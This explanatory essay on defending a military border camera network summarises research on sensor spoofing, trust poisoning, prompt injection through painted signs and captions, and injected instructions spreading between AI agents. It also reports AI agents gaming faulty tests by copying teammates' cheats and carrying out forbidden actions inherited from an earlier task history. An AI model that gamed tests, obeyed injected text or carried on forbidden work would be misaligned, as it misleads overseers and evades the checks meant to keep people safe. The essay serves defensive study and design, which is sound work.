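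An enemy could exploit a single trust score by making a sensor report most objects correctly and hide an important one. Suppose camera 17 correctly reports 19 vehicles in one night but leaves out the twentieth, which is carrying a rocket launcher. Its 95 per cent accuracy might be normal for an uncompromised camera in the dark. In *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) keep a separate score for each suspicious pair of participant (here, a camera) and object. The lowest of these scores limits the participant's overall trust, so correct reports about other vehicles cannot compensate for the missing launcher.

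They tested this on simulated scenes with three to five vehicles, one of which began sending false data after ten frames and continued for ten more. The table gives their results for false data about a single object. It also includes ROBOSAC, which looks for groups of vehicles whose detections agree with those of a trusted vehicle, and LUCIA, which compares the shared features.

| Data shared | Defence | Hidden object: liars flagged | Hidden object: honest vehicles flagged | Invented object: liars flagged | Invented object: honest vehicles flagged |
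|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished detections | MATE | 97% | 15% | 11% | 10% |
| Finished detections | Separate scores | 90% | 3% | 100% | 6% |
| Features | ROBOSAC | 4% | 4% | 2% | 2% |
| Features | LUCIA | 30% | 28% | 27% | 27% |
| Features | MATE | 95% | 26% | 34% | 21% |
| Features | Separate scores | 86% | 1% | 88% | 1% |

In these tests, ROBOSAC and LUCIA flagged vehicles sending false reports barely more often than those sending true ones, though LUCIA did very well against a different attack that disturbed the features everywhere. MATE detected hidden objects well but invented ones poorly, because an invented object has no history to contradict it and the false reports themselves count as evidence that it exists.

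The separate scores worked largely because the researchers left the suspect sensor's own reports out of the evidence they used to judge it. When they included those reports and kept the same threshold, detection fell from 90 to 6 per cent for hidden objects and from 100 per cent to zero for invented ones.

Even the best of these results came with a false-alarm rate of 3 to 6 per cent. If that rate carried over to 39 honest cameras on the border, the server would wrongly distrust one or two of them. Liu and colleagues also concede that a false report lasting only one or two frames may end before their method reacts, and that the method may be unable to resolve a disagreement between a compromised sensor and a single honest observer.

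### Small lies and lies nobody can check

The attacks in the table made whole objects appear or disappear. Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, studied smaller changes, in which a compromised vehicle shifts the apparent position of a real car by up to half a metre per frame. The victim's software tracks the car over several frames to predict where it is going, so these small errors grow into a large one. In 9 of 12 simulated runs on a clear road, the victim braked because another car seemed to be moving into its lane. In 4 of 10 other runs, it braked late for a stopped vehicle in its path.

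Existing defences detected at most about 13 per cent of these gradual attacks. A new defence by Zhang and colleagues detected 58 to 84 per cent on simulated data and about half on data from real vehicles, with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. But it relies on finding unusually strong signals in the shared features, and a border camera sends only finished detections. The researchers point out that finished detections are trivial to change, because the attacker just writes a different position. Camera 17 could move a truck's reported position sideways by an extra two metres every second. No single report would look odd, but after five minutes the truck would appear 600 metres from its true position, perhaps on another road.

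An adversary can also limit its lies to places that nobody else can see. *Zero-Query Transferable Pretend Benign Attacks with Amortized Online Generation for Cooperative Perception* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a "verification asymmetry", in which the most valuable reports are also the hardest to verify because they concern what the receiver cannot see. Its attack evaded two consensus-based defences almost every time. The paper's own defence, which also checks whether objects move consistently over time and tracks each sender's reliability, detected more than 90 per cent of such attacks.

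Zhang and colleagues consider these blind-spot attacks less dangerous for drivers because the affected objects are usually far away. That reasoning does not apply to a headquarters, because its staff cannot see any part of the border for themselves.

Comparing reports over time can work even without an honest majority. *All Vehicles Can Lie* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares what a group of vehicles detects in one frame with a trusted result from the previous frame. Similarity is the number of matching objects divided by the number of distinct objects across both frames. It averaged about 0.8 for honest data and rarely exceeded 0.3 under attack. In tests with five vehicles, the method identified every attacker, even when four of the five were lying, and misjudged at most 6 per cent of the honest vehicles.

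This does not refute the bound of 2*f* + 1, because the method assumes that the first frame is correct. If camera 17 was already sending false frames when the comparison began, the server would use a false frame as the standard. The method would probably also miss the drifting truck, because a slow change would leave successive frames similar.

### Turning trust scores against honest sensors

If a network gives less weight to sensors that disagree with their neighbours, an enemy can try to make an honest sensor disagree. In *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this without compromising any vehicle. They designed objects that a vehicle's lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, detects from some directions but not others. One honest vehicle then misses an object that the others report, and the defence identifies that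 vehicle as the source of the contradiction. Across four defences, the attack got the chosen vehicle flagged or suppressed in up to 88 per cent of scenarios. Most of the evaluation used existing driving data, but measurements on full-size prototypes confirmed the intended effect on lidar.

As a remedy, each vehicle marks the areas where its own view is doubtful, and the defence ignores those areas when it calculates trust. This reduced the attack's success rate by 35 to 100 per cent, depending on the case. The researchers think this does not fully solve the problem, because a defence sensitive enough to catch subtle false reports will also react to subtle disagreements that an enemy has arranged.

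On the border, an enemy might place such an object where neighbouring cameras detect it but camera 18 doesn't, wait for the server to discard camera 18, and then drive through the gap. The server should therefore keep recording a suspect camera's reports, but give them less weight and alert an officer. The officer can send a drone to check the disputed place before deciding which camera to remove.

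### Cameras that are wrong together

Marzullo's bound assumes that sensors fail independently. Suppose a camouflage pattern has a 10 per cent chance of fooling a camera's classifier, and five cameras watch the same truck. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least three miss it is about 0.9 per cent. If they all run the same model and the pattern fools either all of them or none, the chance is 10 per cent. The other four cameras then add no protection against the pattern, even though nobody has compromised the cameras or the network.

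Using different models should help, but perhaps less than designers hope. Zhang and colleagues developed a false-feature attack on one type of model. It succeeded in 87.5 per cent of cases against a vehicle with a different type, compared with 73.3 per cent against a vehicle with the same type. The vehicles converted their features to a common format, which preserved the false position.

Sensors that rely on different physical effects offer better evidence. Paint that confuses a camera doesn't change the vibrations a heavy truck sends through the ground, so the enemy would have to defeat a vibration sensor by some other means, such as driving slowly. However, Liu and colleagues note that researchers have also designed objects that hide from both cameras and lidar. The cameras and vibration sensors should also use separate gateways, so that an enemy who takes over one cannot interfere with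 both types of sensor.

Travel times between cameras can expose some false reports even where only camera 17 is watching. Suppose camera 16 reports a truck at 10:00, and camera 18, two kilometres further along the only road, reports the same truck at 10:02. The truck averaged 60 kilometres an hour and must have passed camera 17. If camera 17 reported an empty road, it was faulty, fooled or compromised. The same calculation would expose false reports of a truck moving at 300 kilometres an hour. It would not expose false reports of a truck that moved at a plausible speed and turned off into the forest before it reached the next camera.

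Marzullo describes a related check for a computer that controls a train. Besides reading track sensors, the program calculates where the train should be from its starting point and the commands it has received. Comparing this position with the sensor readings can expose some faulty sensors. Similarly, an army knows roughly where its own patrols are, so it can check whether camera 17 reports them when they pass. An adversary who can recognise a friendly patrol will report it truthfully and lie only about enemy vehicles, so patrols in unmarked vehicles make a better test.

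None of these checks is quick enough for every decision. A single report from camera 17 may be enough reason to send a drone to look, because a false alarm wastes only a flight. Before firing artillery at the road, officers should want confirmation from another kind of sensor, even if the delay lets a real column escape. But if camera 17 reports an empty road, the report may not prompt a decision for which anyone would seek confirmation, so the army also has to schedule checks on quiet roads.

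### False reports in the training data

If developers retrain the classifier on false reports, the error stays in the model even after the army has removed camera 17.

The army can't avoid this by never retraining its models. Owl Cyber Defense explains that models become less accurate as the world changes, for example when the seasons alter the foliage around camouflaged vehicles. It also describes how an enemy could flood the defenders with drone shapes and flight patterns that will never appear in a real attack. The model would learn to prioritize these and classify the real drones as noise when they come.

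The enemy could do this without hacking anything, by flying decoys in front of uncompromised cameras. The images would be genuine and the labels correct, but together they would misrepresent what an attack looks like. Besides its format and range rules, Owl proposes finer screening that removes known decoys and accepts only "known good data". But a list of known decoys would not include new ones, and accepting only known good data could exclude the images that the developers most need, such as those of a new enemy drone.

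Limits on each camera's contribution have the same drawback. Camera 17 supplies only 2.5 per cent of the images if all forty cameras contribute equally, but it may supply every image of a vehicle that no other camera has seen. For federated learning, Sen and Dasgupta recommend methods of combining updates that tolerate malicious participants. A simple one, taking the median, would limit a compromised camera's influence on the shared model, but it might also discard what a single uncompromised camera had learned about a new type of truck.

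It is safer to hold unusual images back until a patrol, a drone or another kind of sensor has confirmed what they show. Developers can then test each new model on images from sources that the enemy could not have influenced, including examples of the vehicles that matter most. They should also record which camera supplied each image and keep older versions of the model. If the army later finds that camera 17 was compromised in March, it can go back to the February version and retrain without that camera's images. If the enemy used decoys instead, the army would have to remove the images from every camera that recorded them.

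## Can harmful instructions spread between AI agents inside permitted messages?

Harmful instructions can spread inside permitted messages if the messages contain free text and a language model reads them. A false report misleads the command system about the border, but instructions in the text may also change what the planning assistant does next. Unlike ordinary malware, this attack, called prompt injection, can work even if the software that reads the message has no flaws.

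### Why a language model confuses data with orders

Databases once had a similar weakness. In *SQL injection*, an attacker types a database command into a web form that asks for a name, and a badly written site runs the command. Programmers can prevent this by sending commands and data to the database separately. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for the NCSC, explains why language models have no equivalent remedy. A model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text before it, whoever wrote that text. If a recruiter asks a model to score a CV that contains a hidden instruction to approve the candidate, the model may follow it. Developers can mark the CV as data or train the model to give their own instructions priority. Both make the attack harder, but David C thinks developers may never be able to rule it out.

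The danger from the border cameras depends on what they can send. A plain image classifier sends a 43-bit report with no text field, so a compromised one could mislead the planning assistant but could hardly send it instructions.

A *vision-language model* takes in pictures and text and answers in text, so it can write any sentence, not just a useful caption. It also reads signs in the scene, so the enemy may be able to give it instructions without touching the camera. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) points out that this attack does not work on simpler perception systems.

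Not every sensor could run such a model. Rüb and Gerhards (2026), in *Toward a Modular Architecture for Embedded Agent Systems at the Edge*, consider it infeasible on the smallest devices, which have less than 512 kilobytes of working memory, but feasible on gateways with a thousand times as much memory. The planning assistant at headquarters is already realistic. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) lists American projects of this kind, including a June 2025 contract with OpenAI for AI agents that combine intelligence and support decisions.

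### One message from the forest to headquarters

Suppose the army gives its cameras captioning models and adds a language model to the fusion server to summarise each sector. The enemy wants the planning assistant to recommend moving a patrol away from the road. If the enemy controls camera 17, it can write an instruction to recommend this directly into a caption. Otherwise, it can paint the instruction on the side of a truck for a camera to caption.

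| Stage | What may happen to the instruction | What could stop it there |
|---|---|---|
| Scene to caption | The camera's model reads the sign and repeats it | A classifier instead of a captioning model, or software that blurs text in the picture (neither helps if the enemy controls the camera) |
| Crossing the boundary | The checker finds that the caption has a permitted length and permitted characters | A format without free text |
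| Caption to fusion summary | The model on the fusion server copies the instruction, or obeys it and slants the summary | Ordinary software that builds the summary from numerical fields |
| Summary to planning assistant | The assistant treats the instruction as part of its task | An assistant that never receives text from the field |
| Assistant to action | The assistant recommends or orders the move | Limited powers, fixed rules and an officer's decision |

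The fusion summary is the most problematic stage because it hides where the words came from. Camera 17's signature covers only its own report, but the assistant receives a new text from a trusted server. The designers can attach the camera's number to every quoted caption. This helps an investigator but doesn't stop a model from following instructions in the caption.

Summarising can also defeat the attack by accident. If the fusion model shortens a 200-character caption to six words, the instruction will probably disappear. The enemy has to write an instruction that survives two models, and with a diode in place it receives no replies to learn from. It could practise on the captioning model from a captured camera, and on a copy of the assistant's model if the army uses one that anybody can buy.

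### Signs that steer machines

Burbano and colleagues tested whether printed signs could mislead AI models controlling a small robot car. Another vehicle blocked the car's path, so it should have stopped. With no sign, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrongly directed the car to go ahead in 4 per cent of cases. This rose to 88 per cent with a sign on the other vehicle and 93 per cent with a sign beside the path. For InternVL2.5, an open model small enough for field hardware, the error rate was 17 per cent with no sign, 54 per cent with a sign on the vehicle and 42 per cent with one beside the path. In one case, GPT-4o's output mentioned a possible collision, then cited the sign as evidence that it was safe to proceed. The researchers had searched for effective wording and colours, and the wording mattered more.

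*Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who used signs to misdirect a ground vehicle without knowing what the user had asked the model to do. They succeeded in 80 to 98 per cent of trials, depending on which of six models controlled the vehicle. At five metres, the success rate fell to between 5 and 36 per cent because the text became too small to read.

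If a sign 40 centimetres wide works at 2 metres, it would have to be 20 metres wide to appear the same size in the image from a camera watching a road from 100 metres away. A lens with tenfold zoom reduces the required width to 2 metres, which fits on the side of a truck.

Plain notes work less often than carefully designed signs. In *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) photographed a table with fruit, vegetables, three baskets and a printed note, and asked models where a robot arm should put things. Over 5,670 trials, the notes succeeded 27 per cent of the time with GPT-4o, 29 per cent with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5 per cent with Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B.

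A larger Qwen model did worst in the smart-glasses tests in *Devil in the Lens* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), so that last figure is not enough reason to choose a model from the Qwen family. Notes seen through the glasses from one metre away misled Qwen3-VL-235B 67 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. A model that reads better also has more opportunity to follow instructions it reads. An army would therefore have to test the exact model it plans to use, with its own cameras and at realistic distances.

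These experiments used models that are now old. There is less evidence for newer ones, but *Repeat-After-Me* (2026) reports an attack through images that worked on leading models the attackers could access only as ordinary customers. It also reports cases where a written injection failed by itself but succeeded when an image was added.

### From one agent to the next

According to *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026), a demonstration called Morris II first showed that self-copying prompts could spread between AI applications, like a computer worm. A 2024 experiment, Prompt Infection, showed that they could also spread between agents that message each other. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the infection spread faster when all the agents shared one message history.

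*When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, 2026) reports the test closest to a sensor network. Several simulated kitchen robots shared a planner that used GPT-4o-mini and received all their observations in a single request. When the researchers added an instruction to one robot's observations, it also affected the other robots. Giving each robot its own request reduced this spread but did not eliminate it. The researchers ran each attack only five times per condition, so the results are better evidence that an instruction can spread than of how often it does.

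*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports attack success rates for a system of six office-type agents. Harmful instructions passed between agents succeeded 31 per cent of the time, and attacks through the agent that assigns work to the others succeeded 28 per cent of the time. Filters at the edge of the system did not help against the first kind because internal messages did not pass through them. The border network has the same gap because the checker behind the diode inspects camera 17's caption but not the fusion model's messages to the assistant.

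Stronger models resist some of this, and Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) call the risk "real but currently limited" in *Mind Viruses*. They gave one of six coding agents an ideology to spread, such as the idea that AI should dominate humans. It took hold among agents running Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, but not among those running GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. A short warning in the agents' instructions made them almost immune. Few of the ideas survived a second hop, which is encouraging because an instruction from camera 17 needs two hops, first to the fusion model and then to the assistant. However, the researchers had mostly developed these ideas in a network where one hop was enough.

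Agents seem more likely to carry out a harmful plan when it looks like work already in progress. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) gave agents the history of an unfinished task in which an earlier agent had begun to do something forbidden. The agents then carried out the forbidden action in 40 to 95 per cent of cases, depending on the model, against 0 to 5 per cent on normal tasks. The rate was 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when the researchers asked for the action directly. They didn't show the behaviour spreading further by itself. On the border, the fusion server should pass on results but never the record of how another model reached them.

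### Agents that copy each other's cheating

An agent may pick up bad behaviour from another even if no message tells it to. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code could not pass. Their instructions told them not to cheat the test and to report the problem if they could not finish. Cheating meant writing code that recognised the test and returned the answer it expected.

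Agents working alone cheated 7 per cent of the time. In teams, 94 per cent of agents cheated when they could see that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the result, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see six neighbours' code. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

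Agents still copied cheats that a reviewer had rejected. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34 per cent of the agents that then saw them cheated too. Warnings from honest agents worked better, at least before the system had accepted a cheat. In the large networks, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12 per cent with warnings and 30 per cent without them.

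Vaid studied imitation rather than a hostile takeover, and all the tasks were programming problems, not military ones. In most of the experiments, Vaid planted the first cheat. The results also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

A military version is still easy to imagine. Suppose several agents at headquarters are allowed to mark a road as clear only after two kinds of sensor confirm it. If one agent skips the second check and the shared log shows that the system accepted the result, other agents might start skipping it too. A filter that looks for suspicious instructions would find none. Vaid's results also suggest that the army should keep reports from a distrusted camera for investigators, but store them where the planning assistant cannot read them.

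### Fixed formats and filters

A fixed message format is the strongest defence against instructions written in words, but only if every field is fixed. Samarakoon and colleagues required their models to answer in a set form. One field allowed only three values, the colours of the baskets, and the notes still changed which colour the models chose. The form also had a free-text field for the model's reasons, which could carry an instruction to the next model. A free-text field in the border cameras' format would undo most of the benefit of fixing the others.

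If the army still wants captions, it can try to remove instructions from them. David C advises against lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Li and colleagues had more success with a program that finds text in a picture, uses a language model to check whether it looks like an instruction, and blurs it if so. In their test on hazards such as stairs, this cut the attack's success rate against Qwen3-VL-235B from 100 to 15 per cent. An enemy who knew about the program would look for wording that it doesn't flag.

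A camera also has to read some signs, such as a minefield warning that officers need to know about. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) found in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* that existing defences made models ignore useful signs along with hostile ones. When they separated the part of the system that perceives a sign from the part that decides how to respond, misleading signs succeeded about 3 per cent of the time, and the system still followed more than 95 per cent of helpful ones. A 3 per cent success rate may still be too high if the enemy can put up a hundred signs.

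### Keeping the reader away from the controls

Since no filter catches everything, David C recommends designing the system so that a deceived model can do little harm. One rule, from an online discussion between two software developers, is that a model reading somebody's text should have no more privileges than that person. Like Biba's low-water mark policy, this rule is too strict for the border, because a planning assistant that had read one caption from camera 17 would have no more privileges than the camera.

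The solution is to use two models. A reading model receives the captions but has no tools. It can only fill in a form with fixed choices, such as the type of vehicle, whether it is towing something, and whether a person should look at the picture. Ordinary software checks the form, which is all the planning assistant sees. An instruction hidden in a caption therefore never reaches the assistant. It can still make the reading model fill in the form wrongly, but the army can compare the false report with other sensors.

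The assistant's powers need limits too. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) observes, nobody can trick an agent into sending email if it has no way to send any. An assistant that drafts options for officers doesn't need to command drones, change which cameras the fusion server trusts, or search the personnel database. If the army does let it send drones, fixed rules in ordinary software can restrict them to one sector and two flights an hour. Rüb and Gerhards propose running this kind of AI-free check before every action. Like the geo-fence on the Little Bird helicopter, it would stop a flight across the border but not a pointless flight within the permitted area.

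Some designers would add a second AI model to check the first. *PlanFlip* (2026) warns that a checker built on the same model as the planner may have the same blind spot, and proposes using a different model. Vaid's reviewer ran on the same model as the agents it judged and still caught nearly every cheat, but nobody had written those cheats to deceive it, whereas an enemy would try to deceive both the planner and the checker. *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2026) found that attacks on the planning agent succeeded 81 to 86 per cent of the time, and that one corrupted plan spread before any other agent checked it. The checker should therefore review the plan before any other agent receives it.

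### What an officer's approval can add

The last safeguard is an officer who must approve the assistant's proposals. This works best when proposals are rare and the officer can see the evidence behind them. Suppose the assistant makes 90 proposals an hour during an attack, and comparing each one with the original reports takes two minutes. A single officer can check only 30 an hour and has to approve or refuse the other 60 without checking them. The enemy can cause this overload deliberately by choosing when to send its false reports.

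The assistant's explanation may not help much either. In tests by Samarakoon and colleagues, models that obeyed a note almost always mentioned it in their reasons, so an attentive reader could have noticed. But in tests by Li and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-235B gave the wrong direction every time without attributing it to the sign, so an officer reading its answers would have had no clue that a sign was involved.

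The army can make approval more useful by requiring it for fewer actions. The system can turn a camera under fixed rules, but moving a patrol or firing artillery should wait for an officer's approval. The officer should see the original reports, each with the number of the camera it came from, next to the assistant's summary. The designers also have to decide what the system does if nobody answers in time. The safe choice is not to fire artillery, but it is probably better to send a warning to soldiers near the road.
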